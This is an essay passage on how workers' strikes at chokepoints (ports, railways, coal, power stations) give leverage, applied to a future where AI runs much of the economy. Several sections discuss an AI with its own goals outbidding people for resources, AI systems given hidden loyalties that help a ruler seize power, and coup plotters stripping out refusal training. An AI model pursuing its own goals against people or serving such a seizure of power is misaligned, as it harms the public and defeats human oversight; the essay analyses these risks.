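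Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land because farmers and states wanted it, whether or not they were a threat, so the comparison with them is less comforting than Barnett intends. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if an AI took nothing from them. But even without attacking people, an AI can make them worse off by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Whether the AI would do so depends partly on whether its goals are satiable, meaning that beyond some point more resources are worth little to it. Once θ reaches 1 and people can no longer make the AI worse off, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. If its goals are insatiable, it gives up more and more by leaving them their share as it becomes more capable, so it has to care almost entirely about them. Mohseni grants that an AI with satiable goals doesn't need this near-perfect alignment.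 People who want to be able to correct the AI would still need it to care somewhat, because correction could interfere even with a modest goal.

An AI with satiable goals gives up less by treating people well, but this does not give workers more leverage. If the AI can already achieve its goals almost fully without people, it would lose little from a strike.

Growth could help workers more. Suppose AI makes resources fifty times as productive in people's hands, instead of five. They need only 0.02 to be as well off as before. If it still takes 0.1 to keep them working, an AI that gives them only that much still gives them five times what they need. The limit on θ rises to 0.9, and being needed protects people below that limit, however hard the AI bargains.

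The workers' better bargain depends on x̄ staying at 0.1 while everything else becomes cheaper. If the same progress reduces the cost of feeding and housing workers, x̄ may fall below x_h again, and a strong bargainer could keep people working for less than they had before AI.

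## Dockers and railway workers: small groups that can stop trade

In November 2026, a contract dispute involving about 250 security guards threatened to stop much of the cargo at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. The guards check credentials and patrol terminals that handle roughly 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's (Los Angeles Times, *Port workers could strike as union fails to extend contract*, 2026). They make up about 2% of their union's workforce at the two ports, but thousands of dockers and clerks were likely to honor their picket line. The two sides reached a tentative deal on the day the contract ran out (Los Angeles Times, *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal*, 2026), and the ports stayed open. Neither side published the terms, so it is hard to know how much the guards gained by threatening to strike.

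Many people could learn to check credentials, and workers who can replace each other usually undercut each other, like the two repair crews in the earlier example. The guards still had leverage because of where they worked and because other workers would not pass them. This is positional power, the power workers have when stopping their task stops many others. Many dockers and railway workers have it because they work at a chokepoint, a task or place that a large flow must pass through and that has no quick substitute.

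### Position, scarcity and numbers

In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguishes associational power, which workers gain by forming unions, parties and other organizations, from structural power, which comes from their location in the economy. Structural power can result from a tight labor market or from a group's strategic location in a key industry. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver calls these two forms of structural power marketplace and workplace bargaining power, respectively. Positional power is close to workplace bargaining power.

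A few crane drivers can halt a terminal even if many other people could learn to drive a crane. By contrast, a welder with a rare skill can get a raise by threatening to resign, even if her absence would delay only one job. Ten thousand parcel carriers can disrupt a city if they all stop, but each alone delays only one round.

AI guidance could make the welder's skill less scarce, but the crane would still be a chokepoint. The crane drivers would then depend more on keeping replacements out, which requires organization as well as a position at the chokepoint.

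Organized workers can also use their position to support other workers. In July 2026, a sugar refinery near Oakland, California, hired non-union workers to unload a ship while its own workers were on strike. Dockers then walked out in sympathy and shut terminals at the Port of Oakland, as Chirls (2026) reports in *Walkout by union dockworkers shuts down Oakland terminals*. The terminals reopened the next day. The refinery workers had been on strike for five weeks without a comparable effect on trade.

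### Estimating positional power

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone used input-output tables to try to measure how much disruption workers could cause. Binder later used the same kind of tables to study automation. Perrone's *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983) and a companion article on wages appeared after his death, both edited by Wright. Wallace, Rubin and Griffin (1989) applied the idea to American workers in *The Positional Power of American Labor*.

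Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output: 5 from railways, 20 from steelworks, 25 from car factories and 50 from everything else. The steelworks cannot get ore without the railways, and the car factories cannot work without steel. A rail strike then stops 50 units, ten times the railways' own output. If the steelworks can sell elsewhere, a strike in the car factories stops only their own 25 units. The railway workers have more positional power, although their industry is the smallest of the three.

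New Politics' *In Search of Worker Strategy* reports that Perrone was surprised to find that positional power had some effect on wages but little on how readily workers went on strike. One explanation from bargaining theory is that if both sides know a strike would be very damaging, the employer may pay more to avoid it. But industries that many others depend on may also pay well for other reasons, such as having large firms, so the wage result is only modest evidence of leverage.

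Input-output tables also leave out much of what matters in a strike. They describe whole industries, so they do not list port guards separately. They record what firms bought over a year, but not how long the firms could have waited for it or where else they could have bought it.

*The Economic Costs of Disruptions in Container Shipments* (Arnold, Cammarata and colleagues, 2006), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, estimated how far other routes, domestic production and existing stocks could reduce the losses from a port closure. About $25 million worth of imported lighting and wiring equipment passed through Los Angeles and Long Beach each day. If the ports closed for a week, other routes could bring in about $9 million of that a day, American factories could make another $8 million, and buyers could take $2 million from their stocks, leaving a daily shortfall of $6 million.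 An estimate that ignored these adjustments would overstate the losses in construction more than fourfold.

### What the 2002 lockout cost

On September 29, 2002, employers closed 29 ports on the US West Coast and locked out about 10,500 dockers, whom they accused of slowing work on purpose. A slowdown is a partial refusal to work, and the employers preferred a complete stoppage to paying for slow work. The ports reopened after 11 days, when President George W. Bush obtained a court injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act. That November the two sides agreed on a six-year contract that let the employers bring in new technology.

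Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because they cover different closures.

| Estimate | Closure covered | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast commissioned by the employers | 10 days, whole West Coast | $1.9 billion |
| The same forecast after CBO's adjustment | 10 days, whole West Coast | $470 million |
| Estimate by the economist Patrick Anderson | The actual lockout | About $170 million |
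| CBO's own estimate | One week, Los Angeles and Long Beach only | $65 million to $150 million |

CBO objected that the employers' forecast counted money that American importers would have paid to foreign suppliers, which was the suppliers' loss if the goods never arrived. The forecast also measured business revenue, which was 8.2 times wages in port-related business, whereas national output was 2.0 times wages. Multiplying the forecast of $1.9 billion by 2.0/8.2 gives about $470 million. CBO considered even this too high because it still assumed that firms could do little to adjust.

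CBO's lowest figure is based on what importers pay for faster delivery. Earlier research found that each day of delay costs an importer about 0.8% of the value of the goods. If the two ports closed for a week and then took three weeks to clear the backlog, four weeks of cargo, worth about $16 billion, would arrive an average of 3.5 days late. The delay would cost about $450 million, or $65 million for each day of closure. The high figure comes from a simulation that probably overstates the loss, since it leaves out the extra imports that would arrive once the ports reopened.

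These two ports handled about two-thirds of the West Coast's container trade by value, so CBO's range would be somewhat higher for the whole coast but still far below $1.9 billion. Anderson said in the Los Angeles Times' *Tallying Port Dispute's Costs* that to lose a billion dollars a day, someone would have to "sink the ships, not delay them."

High forecasts have persisted. Before the West Coast talks of 2014, Heavy Duty Trucking reported a study that again predicted losses of $1.9 billion a day, this time for a five-day stoppage. Those talks led to months of delays and a short lockout, but Beacon Economics' *Putting Perspective on the Ports* (2015) concluded that the American economy had not come close to a crisis.

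Dockers can have leverage even when a stoppage costs the national economy little, because their leverage depends on how much it costs the employers and anyone who can put pressure on them. National output counts an air freight company's extra business against a shipping line's losses, but the shipping line still bears those losses. In 2002, Honda put its losses at $83 million, and a car plant in Fremont, California, stopped its assembly lines for a week because parts were stuck in Oakland. Neither company was a party to the port talks, but both had reason to press for a quick end to the stoppage.

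### Three days on the East and Gulf Coasts

On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockers went on strike at ports that handle more than half of American container traffic. They returned after three days with a tentative agreement to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to more than $60 over six years, according to CBS News' *Dockworkers and port operators strike labor deal, again dodging strike*. The two sides put off the dispute over automation and settled it in January, a week before a second strike was due.

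Forecasts of the daily cost ran to billions of dollars, but they need the same caution as those for 2002. The strike also lasted only three days, too short for most of the losses to build up. The employers were probably responding to what a long strike would have cost them. They had offered raises of almost 50% before the walkout, so the strike itself accounts for only part of the increase.

The dockers also had good reason to think the government would not send them back to work. President Joe Biden had said he would not use the Taft-Hartley Act, and an election was a month away.

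### Other routes and full warehouses

A port is a chokepoint only if ships cannot easily use another port. Diversion from the West Coast is difficult because it has few natural harbors. But when contract talks dragged on there in 2022 and 2023, some shippers sent cargo through East and Gulf Coast ports, as the Los Angeles Times' *West Coast dockworkers, employers reach tentative contract agreement* (2023) reports. The dockers still got a new contract, though some of the work they were bargaining over had moved elsewhere. After an earlier lockout, in 2002, some companies planned to keep their new routes permanently.

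The longer a port stays closed, the more cargo shippers reroute. CBO assumed that if Los Angeles and Long Beach shut for three years, 35% of their usual container imports would enter the country elsewhere in the first year and 70% by the third. Daily costs would first rise as stocks ran out and then fall as firms adapted. This favors strikes that outlast stocks but end before firms can build new terminals.

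Passengers may have alternatives too. In May 2026, 3,500 workers went on strike at the Long Island Rail Road, the busiest commuter railway in the United States. Their five unions represent about half the railway's workers, and the strike stopped service for nearly 300,000 daily passengers. Isidore (2026) calculates in *Deal reached to end strike at largest US commuter railroad* that the strike cost the railway about $2 million in fares each weekday. Some employers kept operating by using remote-work plans they had made during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Some Long Island employers leaned into remote work* (Ocasio, 2026).

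The strike lasted three days. The Teamsters (2026), whose members include the railway's locomotive engineers, called the deal a historic win. City Journal's *Hochul's Measured Victory in the LIRR Strike* (2026) called it at least a modest victory for New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, because she had ruled out extra fare and tax increases. The reported terms included a 4.5% raise in the fourth year, compared with the 3% that management had offered. The pressure on Hochul was probably more political than financial, since the railway lost little money and she was running for reelection.

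A short stoppage can be expensive when goods are perishable or when factories use just-in-time production, receiving parts shortly before they need them, as the Fremont plant did. But firms that keep little stock often have good logistics departments, and the Fremont plant flew in 40 containers of parts from Japan. CBO also estimated that almost two-thirds of container imports at Los Angeles and Long Beach were finished goods, whose delay rarely stops a factory. Even perishable cargo can be less vulnerable than it looks. The fruit company Dole first expected to lose $2.4 million in the 2002 lockout, but later put its losses at $250,000 to $500,000.

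Large stocks of goods can make even a widespread stoppage bearable. On October 30, 2026, dockers and seafarers struck at 113 ports in 22 countries to protest against arms shipments and demand better conditions, according to Reuters' *Dockworkers Strike Continues Friday Against Arms Shipments* (2026). Organizers claimed the strike would delay cargo worth $2.8 billion, but Reuters could not verify this claim. Experts quoted in ETV Bharat's *Dockworkers Worldwide Strike Against Arms Shipments And To Demand Better Working Conditions* (2026) expected a one-day strike to have little effect on global trade, except on perishable and urgent goods.

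A one-day strike can still be useful as a warning. In August 2026, dockers stopped work for 24 hours at six German ports during pay talks for about 11,000 workers. Their union's negotiator said the strike was meant to show that they were serious, Simsek (2026) reports in *German port strike disrupts cargo operations at key hubs including Hamburg*. Such a strike costs workers a day's pay and makes the threat of a longer one more credible. But warnings also give firms time to stock up. Many retailers had expected trouble in 2002 and ordered early, which is one reason the lockout did less damage than the employers' study had predicted.

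### A vital job that nobody missed quickly

The outcome was very different for about 300 signal workers at Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC), a freight railway. When they went on strike on May 31, 2026, CPKC (2026) announced that it had contingency plans and that trains were still running, even though these workers install, test and repair the signals and communications that trains use between Vancouver and Montreal. The company also urged them to accept binding arbitration, in which an outsider decides the terms.

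Nearly nine in ten signals workers at CPKC rejected the company's terms, according to Railroad Workers United's *Rail & Labor News from RWU* (2026). Yet after almost three months they agreed to arbitration and went back to work, as CityNews' *Signals workers' strike at CPKC ends, binding arbitration coming* (2026) reports. An arbitrator may still award them a good contract, but the strike did not force the company to offer one.

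The signal maintainers who went on strike at CPKC slightly outnumbered the guards in the Los Angeles dispute and were almost certainly harder to train. But signals keep working after their maintainers leave, and a company can often find someone to make the most urgent repairs. The guards' picket line, by contrast, could have emptied the terminals within hours.

A strike by the technicians who maintain an AI-run system can take weeks or months to have much effect, even if their work is hard to automate. They would have more leverage if operators, drivers or guards refused to work alongside the strikers' replacements.

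### Governments that end strikes

In 2022, about 115,000 American freight railway workers in 12 unions were negotiating a contract. The railways' trade association forecast that a stoppage would cost more than $2 billion a day. Members of four unions rejected a settlement the Biden administration had helped broker, largely over sick leave and unpredictable schedules. In December, a week before a strike could have begun, Congress passed a law imposing the settlement on all 12 unions, and Biden signed it. The workers got raises of 24% over five years, but the Senate voted down a proposal for seven days of paid sick leave.

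No stoppage took place, so there is no cost to measure. The threat of a strike probably still helped the workers, because a board appointed by Biden recommended the raises while a strike was possible. But the threat could not win them anything more once Congress made a strike unlawful.

The Railway Labor Act, which covers American railways, requires long mediation before a strike and lets the president appoint emergency boards to propose terms. The Long Island dispute went through two such boards. The workers could then strike because Congress did not intervene and federal law exempted them from New York's ban on strikes by public employees. Congress could tolerate a commuter strike in one region much more easily than a national freight strike.

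The Taft-Hartley Act, which covers most other private employers, lets a president ask a court to suspend a strike or lockout for 80 days if it endangers national health or safety. Bush used it in 2002 to make employers reopen the ports. Other governments can act faster. During Italy's general strike on October 30, 2026, the government ordered transport workers back to work, and ETV Bharat reports that the strike disrupted transport less than expected.

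So the more of the economy workers can stop, the more reason a government has to forbid them to strike. Input-output tables do not capture this difficulty. Dockers or technicians in a dispute with a private owner may hope the government will stay out. But if a small group were using AI to hold political power, workers would be striking against the people who wrote the strike laws.

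## Coal, electricity and strikes against governments

Strikes helped bring down two governments in the United Kingdom in 1974. In February, Edward Heath lost a general election that he had called during a miners' dispute. In May, a strike centered on power stations ended Northern Ireland's first power-sharing government. The strikers' opponents could send in soldiers, and Heath's government could also change the law. Yet ten years later, British miners struck for almost a year against Margaret Thatcher's government and returned to work without a settlement.

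### Two victories for the miners

The National Union of Mineworkers (NUM) led all three miners' disputes, and coal was Britain's main fuel for electricity at the start of each.

| | 1972 | 1973–74 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Seven-week strike from January | Overtime ban from November, then a strike in February | Strike of almost a year from March |
| Support | Almost all miners | Almost all miners | Many pits in Nottinghamshire and the Midlands kept working |
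| Coal at power stations | Plentiful at some, but pickets blocked other supplies | 16.2 million tons in early December | 23 million tonnes in March |
| Government response | Emergency power cuts | Three-day working week | More oil, and police protection for working pits |
| Result | Large raise | Heath lost an election | No settlement |

In January 1972, officials expected pickets at power stations to achieve little because most of the coal was already inside (Phillips 2006, *The 1972 Miners' Strike*). But a coal station also needs oil to light its boilers and diesel for the machines that move the coal. Because transport unions refused to carry coal, the miners needed only a few pickets at the pits and sent the rest to power stations. There they concentrated on stopping oil and other supplies, according to Taylor's *National Coal Strike 1972*.

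The government declared a state of emergency a month into the strike. By the end, 12 power stations had closed and 1.4 million people were out of work, according to Counterfire, a socialist website that sympathizes with the miners.

The best-known picket closed a coke depot at Saltley in Birmingham, but Phillips thinks this had little practical effect because the depot held only a small fraction of the fuel that power stations needed. Longannet, a power station in Fife, mattered more because it was probably supplying half of southern Scotland's electricity by mid-February. As many as 2,500 pickets gathered there, but the police kept it open, using a tenth of Scotland's police resources. Meanwhile, train drivers refused to take Longannet's spare coal to another large station, which stopped the coal without a confrontation at the gates.

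The government had planned to limit the miners' raise to 7% or 8%. An official inquiry recommended about that much plus another 11% to 13%, and the miners won further concessions before they returned to work.

In the next dispute, the miners began with an overtime ban, which let them keep their basic pay while coal output fell by almost 30%. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, Heath told Parliament in January 1974 that power stations had lost 3.6 million tons of stock in five weeks. He said that if stocks had kept falling by almost a million tons a week, the remaining 16.2 million tons would have dropped to a critical level of about 7 million by early February.

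Heath admitted that his government had been wrong to let coal stocks run down in 1972. This time it restricted electricity early and put most of industry on a three-day week. Electricity use fell by about 21%, and stocks lasted longer. But firms lost output and many other workers lost wages because of the restrictions, while the miners lost much less from their overtime ban. The miners then voted for a full strike, and Heath called an election over who governed Britain. His party won slightly more votes than Labour but fewer seats. The result did not show clear public support for the miners, but the new Labour government soon gave them a better deal.

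### Why the miners lost in 1984–85

Some accounts trace the miners' defeat to a report that Conservatives under Nicholas Ridley wrote in 1977, while in opposition. It leaked to *The Economist* the following year, and Saville (1985) treats it as the government's plan. The report proposed building up coal stocks, preparing to import coal, encouraging haulage firms to hire non-union drivers, and equipping power stations to burn oil as well as coal.

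*A War of Position* (Vinen, 2019), which draws on government papers released since 2010, finds little evidence that ministers ever went back to the Ridley report. Conservative headquarters even had trouble finding a copy. The report also suggested buying off powerful groups of workers and picking a fight in a less vulnerable industry than coal. In February 1981, Thatcher's government gave way, dropping a list of pit closures within a week under threat of a national strike. It then built up coal stocks, at first mainly to deter a strike. Ridley's group had anticipated several of the tactics used in 1984, but the supply of coal and oil to the power stations explains more of the outcome than those plans do.

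David Metz, who worked at the Department of Energy during the strike, writes in *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* (History Today, 2004) that if every pit had stopped, the 23 million tonnes of coal at power stations, together with more oil and nuclear power, would have maintained supplies for about six months. But rationing would have had to start well before the coal ran out, so the government would have been in a strong position for only about three months, whereas many miners stayed out for almost a year.

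The strike was never complete. The NUM held no national ballot, and 73% of Nottinghamshire miners voted against striking in a local ballot. At the end of March, about 60 of the country's 170 pits were still producing some coal. Weekly deliveries to power stations rose from 300,000 tonnes in early April to 650,000 by September.

Oil also replaced much of the coal. Before the strike, coal generated more than 80% of Britain's electricity. From April to December 1984, oil generated 44%, according to Hansard (1985), so coal generated at most 56%.

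By a rough calculation, deliveries at those weekly rates came to about 10 million tonnes between April and August. According to Hansard (1984), power stations had 15.5 million tonnes left at the end of August. Without the working pits, they would have had only 5 or 6 million, less than the level Heath had called critical a decade earlier. If coal had kept its usual share of generation, the stations would have burned at least 7 million tonnes more and had about 8 million left. Losing either the working pits or the other fuels that replaced coal would therefore have put the government in serious trouble before winter.

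In July 1984, Walter Marshall, who ran the electricity board, told Thatcher that supplies were safe until June 1985. Jones reports in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike* that Marshall's forecast depended on the working pits, and that "very little else mattered." Marshall also relied on power-station staff, who ran oil plants above their rated capacity and nuclear plants past their overhaul dates. Leaders of the power workers' unions told him privately that a victory for the NUM's left-wing leaders would undermine their own moderate leadership.

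The split among the miners probably explains the strike's defeat better than anything else. Coal stocks gave the government time, but they would have run out if all the miners had stopped work. According to Vinen, much of the coal that power stations burned during the strike was mined after it began. Policing mattered mainly because some miners wanted to work and needed to get past the pickets.

Even so, the government had not foreseen the split. Ministers had tried to give Midlands miners better prospects, hoping they would vote against a strike, but expected every miner to obey if the union called one. The owners of an AI-run system could try something similar by promising secure jobs to technicians at some of its sites. This might be cheaper than stockpiling enough parts to survive a complete stoppage.

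### Copper and driverless trucks

In February 2017, about 2,500 workers went on strike at Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine. BHP, which runs the mine, stopped production. The mine supplied about 5% of the world's copper, but buyers had stocks and other suppliers, so the strike hurt BHP much more than it hurt the public.

After 43 days, the workers used a legal right to extend their old contract for 18 months. They gave up the bonus BHP had offered, but the extension let them negotiate their next contract under a new labor law that was about to take effect and was more favorable to unions. In 2018, they settled without a strike and received bonuses of more than $20,000 each. Waiting made sense for them because their bargaining position was about to improve, whereas workers who expect robots to replace them have reason to act before their position weakens.

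BHP has since introduced driverless haul trucks at Escondida and converted the fleet at Spence, another of its Chilean mines. A strike by drivers stops ore from moving at once, but driverless trucks can keep running for a while if their mechanics walk out. As with the signal workers at CPKC, a strike by the remaining workers may take much longer to have an effect.

The union at Escondida has so far kept its leverage as the mine converts to driverless trucks. In August 2024, early in the conversion, the union struck for a few days and won bonuses of about $32,000 per worker. The mine still needed people to drive many of its trucks, operate its shovels and maintain its machinery.

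### How power workers brought down a government

On May 15, 1974, the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) began a strike against Northern Ireland's new government, the executive. In it, unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The UWC, a Protestant unionist group, opposed both power-sharing and a planned council linking the north with the Irish Republic.

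Many people went to work on the first morning, but the UWC had supporters in the power stations. Northern Ireland had five stations and no cable to the British grid. The most important was Ballylumford, near Larne, which had hundreds of staff, most of them Protestant. Even if only some stopped work, they could close factories whose workers had not joined the strike.

| Date | Electricity supply |
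|---|---|
| May 15 | Power cuts begin, and several large factories close by lunchtime |
| May 19 | Power workers have been supplying about half of demand, and the UWC has called for an all-out strike |
| May 21 | The grid is running in two parts, each dependent on one station with greatly reduced output |
| May 27 | Ballylumford workers walk out, leaving technical staff to run the station |
| May 28 | The executive falls |

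The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers’ Council strike* reports that on the first day, the UWC made an agreement with the electricity service that avoided a complete shutdown at Ballylumford. Because some power was still flowing, the strikers could threaten further cuts. Four days later, an electricity official said the service was working on a "razor's edge," according to Papers Past's *Northern Ireland facing chaos*.

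Partial operation was also dangerous. Hume (1974), the minister responsible for electricity, warned on May 21 that either part of the grid could collapse at any moment. The western part depended on a single generating set that had been having mechanical problems. Toward the end of the strike, the UWC demanded output so low that it risked a fault, according to Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014).

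Nationalist ministers threatened to resign unless the British government acted. Early on May 27, soldiers took over fuel distribution. Workers' Liberty reports that they had technical problems at refineries and that, for the first few hours, less oil moved than under the UWC's own plan. Soldiers could drive tankers and clear roads, but the army had few people trained to run power stations, and even experienced operators need time to learn a new station's boilers and controls. The army would also have depended on engineers and managers who might have left if troops had moved in.

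The Workers Solidarity Movement's *When British army chiefs refused to obey orders* (1994) instead blames a virtual mutiny by senior officers. This anarchist article is weak evidence for such a serious charge, and the army did take over fuel distribution. Some officers may have been reluctant, but the stations would have been hard to run regardless.

Brian Faulkner, the unionist who led the executive, wanted the British government to talk to the UWC. The government refused, and he and his unionist colleagues resigned on May 28, two weeks after the strike began.

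Loyalist paramilitaries, who supported the union with Britain, also enforced the strike by blocking roads and intimidating people who tried to go to work. They murdered 39 civilians during the strike, 33 of them in bombings in Dublin and Monaghan, according to The Irish News' *Ulster Workers’ Council strike*. The strike therefore does not show what a peaceful refusal by a few hundred power workers would have achieved.

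A second strike, in 1977, helps separate the effects of electricity and intimidation. CAIN's *The Grand Old Duke of York* explains that the unionist politician Ian Paisley believed the tactic could work again. Paramilitaries again tried to enforce the strike, but the Ballylumford workers did not join, and it failed because intimidation without control of electricity was not enough. Electricity was not the only difference, since the authorities also responded more firmly and unionists were more divided.

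### The Kapp Putsch

Workers have also used general strikes to defend elected governments. On March 13, 1920, several thousand troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician and official, as chancellor. Army commanders refused to order their men to fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. Trade unions and Social Democratic leaders called a general strike, and millions of people joined. Berlin lost its trams and much of its gas, water and electricity.

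Many officials also refused to work for Kapp, and the central bank would not pay out money on his authority. He gave up on March 17. The strike had stopped the trams and cut off electricity, while the officials' refusal kept ministries from carrying out his orders, so ending only one of them would not have let him govern. Splits in the army also weakened him, so the strike was not the only cause of his defeat.

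After the workers defeated the coup, the unions continued the strike to demand political reforms. But the government needed the workers less once it was back in power. It kept few of the promises it had made to end the strike, and it sent troops against armed workers in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal-mining region.

### A ruler with AI

AI could do much of the work that officials refused to do for Kapp. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers. It argues that AI systems loyal to one person could take over this work, removing a check on power that laws have never had to provide.

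They also warn that someone could give AI systems hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at designing weapons, planning strategy or attacking computer networks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of advanced AI projects, even in established democracies.

A would-be ruler with AI but no robots could replace some workers but not others. If the AI had access to the necessary systems, it could draft decrees, assign police patrols and manage payments without any willing clerks, but it could not repair a boiler pump. If Kapp had had such an AI, the officials' refusal would have hurt him much less, but Berlin's power workers could still have cut off the city's electricity.

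The ruler would be most vulnerable soon after seizing power. Coal plants may need an operator within hours, and the Kapp Putsch lasted only four days. A ruler who had not secured the power stations in advance might lose control before any factory could produce replacement robots.

But the Ulster strike also suggests how such a ruler could respond. If a few hundred people can shut down a region's electricity, a ruler may only have to bribe or threaten a few hundred people to keep it running. Armed drones might make these threats easier to carry out well before robots can do the technicians' work, so AI could help a ruler coerce workers the ruler still depends on. Workers would be safer if many different groups refused together, as in 1920.

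Davidson and his colleagues also want safeguards in AI systems. Training AI to refuse to help with coups could replace some of the protection that disobedient officials provided in 1920, but only if plotters could not remove the training or secretly give the AI a different loyalty.

### Strikes that also hurt the public

People and data centers depend on the same electricity supply. A total blackout would stop water pumps and endanger hospital patients, possibly including the strikers' families, so an AI or its owners might reasonably doubt that power workers would go through with one.

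A blackout could worsen people's terms by hurting them more than it hurts the AI. Suppose people lose 30 units and the AI loses 20. Under the equal-gain rule, the settlement gives people 5 units less. If a smaller power cut makes the AI lose 10 units and people only 2, the settlement gives people 4 units more.

Workers might therefore start with the data centers. Many large ones have their own high-voltage connections, so operators could reduce their supply without cutting off the surrounding streets. If the AI did not respond, they could cut further, sparing homes for as long as possible. Schelling noted in his 1956 essay that dividing a threat into small steps makes it more credible, because carrying out the first few shows that the rest may follow. The UWC's reduced output had a similar effect, though it did not spare the public.

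Harm to the public does not always turn people against a strike. Between February 1 and 14, 1972, as the power supply worsened, the share of people who thought the miners were justified rose from 54% to 66%. Phillips takes these figures from polls the Conservative Party itself commissioned. But they cover only two weeks of a strike by workers whom many people already considered underpaid.

Graduated cuts fail if someone else decides where the remaining electricity goes. If workers halve a power station's output while the AI still controls the grid's switches, it could supply its own data centers and cut off homes. The workers would need to control the switches themselves or have people at the data centers join them. Generators at the data centers cause a similar problem, because a cut to the public grid hurts households first for as long as the generators have fuel. As Hume warned, a grid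 running at very low output may also collapse, even if the strikers don't intend it.

Strikers can also provide emergency cover by keeping enough people at work to protect life and prevent lasting damage. Hansard (1972) records that the British government's arrangements to supply the sick that year depended on the miners' cooperation. Local pickets did not always follow national promises. The NUM had agreed to help with safety work underground, but Phillips reports that only 31 of 289 mines had full safety cover by early February. Without this work, a mine can flood or become unsafe, and a settlement may not repair the damage.

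Emergency cover works best if the system can separate vital uses from the rest. If the crew that keeps a hospital supplied also keeps a data center running, the strikers must either put patients at risk or lose some of their leverage. An AI's owners could deliberately make this worse by putting hospital records or water controls in the same data centers as their most profitable services.

Essential-service rules are meant to settle such questions before a strike. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, counts electricity as an essential service, so its standards let governments restrict or ban strikes by power workers. In return, it expects governments to offer those workers arbitration or a similar safeguard. A rule that requires only a minimum service can leave workers with leverage, unless the minimum includes most of what an AI-run system needs.

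The same rules can remove that leverage if the government defines the minimum too broadly. Thatcher's ministers considered new limits on strikes in essential services, but most thought including the miners would be a mistake. They expected better results from measures that needed no new law, especially larger coal stocks. A ruler who had seized power with AI could declare every data center essential. Workers could still refuse to keep the centers running, but the rules would no longer protect them from punishment.

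If the AI pursues its own goals, the public's suffering may put no pressure on it. Owners and elected governments have to answer to people without electricity, but such an AI might respond only to what happens to its chips. Power workers would then have to disrupt the AI's operations before they ran out of food, money or public support. Starting with small power cuts makes their threat more credible, but it also gives the AI time to buy generators and train replacements.

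## How struck systems keep running

The US government had been preparing for at least two years when its air traffic controllers went on strike on August 3, 1981. It had no software or robots that could do their work, yet most airline flights kept operating. Employers have long gotten through strikes without robots, and an AI-run system could copy many of their methods. How well those methods work depends on who else knows the strikers' jobs and how much decline in service customers will accept.

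### Replacing 11,000 air traffic controllers

The controllers worked for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and their union, PATCO, wanted higher pay, a shorter week and better pensions. The strike was illegal, and President Ronald Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, by Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, reports that 1,650 returned and the other 11,350 lost their jobs. *Air Traffic Control System*, a special investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a similar figure of about 11,400 strikers in a workforce of 17,272.

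About 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike worked alongside 900 military controllers and about 3,000 supervisors. Together they equaled roughly a third of the old workforce. Many of the supervisors had regularly directed aircraft at busy times, and the FAA had renewed the qualifications of about a thousand other managers in the months before the strike.

A third of the workforce could not handle all the flights, so the FAA reduced traffic. It made airlines cut their schedules by a quarter, and at first by half at the busiest airports. It then spread the remaining flights evenly through the day. The FAA had staffed each facility for its busiest hours, so without those peaks one controller could often cover airspace that two or more had shared. The stand-ins worked 60-hour weeks at first and spent at least six hours a day directing aircraft, compared with no more than four before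 the strike.

NTSB investigators found that in the first two months, the system could handle 75% to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. Private pilots bore more of the cuts. In the year from October 1981, airline flights under air traffic control fell by 6% and private flights by 25%. By May 1983, the FAA said it could handle as much traffic as before the strike, though it was still spacing flights out.

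Rebuilding the workforce took much longer. The FAA's training school received more than 45,000 applications within four weeks, but recruits needed months of classes and then long on-the-job training. In September 1985, the FAA had about 12,500 controllers, compared with 16,200 at the time of the strike, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The drop was partly deliberate, because the FAA had decided it could manage with several thousand fewer controllers. But it was also short of fully qualified ones. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) found that it still had about 2,400 fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike, and that 45% of trainees failed. By October 1991, the FAA was only 4% short of its overall staffing goal, but staffing at some facilities differed substantially from its standards, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

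Opinions on safety after the strike became less favorable during the 1980s. The NTSB concluded in 1981 that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures. Accident rates did not rise over the next two years, though the FAA's records of near misses were too incomplete to show whether safety had changed. Later in the decade, the Flight Safety Foundation, a consultant to GAO, judged the system less safe than before the strike. GAO advised the FAA to restrict traffic until it had enough fully qualified controllers.

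In bargaining terms, the stand-ins were the government's inside option and the new recruits its outside option. Recruits alone would have been almost useless in August 1981 because they still had to be trained. Reagan could dismiss the strikers for good because supervisors and soldiers kept aircraft flying in the meantime and the public put up with fewer flights.

An AI-run system may have fewer people who can fill in for strikers. If AI has taken over the supervisors' jobs, hardly anyone outside the striking crew will know how to replace a bearing or restart a chiller. The AI could redraw the schedule as the FAA did, probably faster and better, but it would still need people to do the remaining work.

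### The phone strike that callers hardly noticed

In August 1983, about 675,000 workers went on strike at AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the American telephone network. The strike lasted 22 days, according to the American postal workers' union (APWU, 2025). Machines already connected most calls, and the company had roughly 250,000 managers who could handle the rest.

Two days into the strike, The Christian Science Monitor's *US phone union hopes for new strike talks soon* reported that calls people dialed themselves were going through smoothly, but anyone who needed an operator or directory information had to wait. A month later, the Monitor's *Automation turns job security into major union battle cry* said the system had run well without the strikers, which pleased the public and worried many workers.

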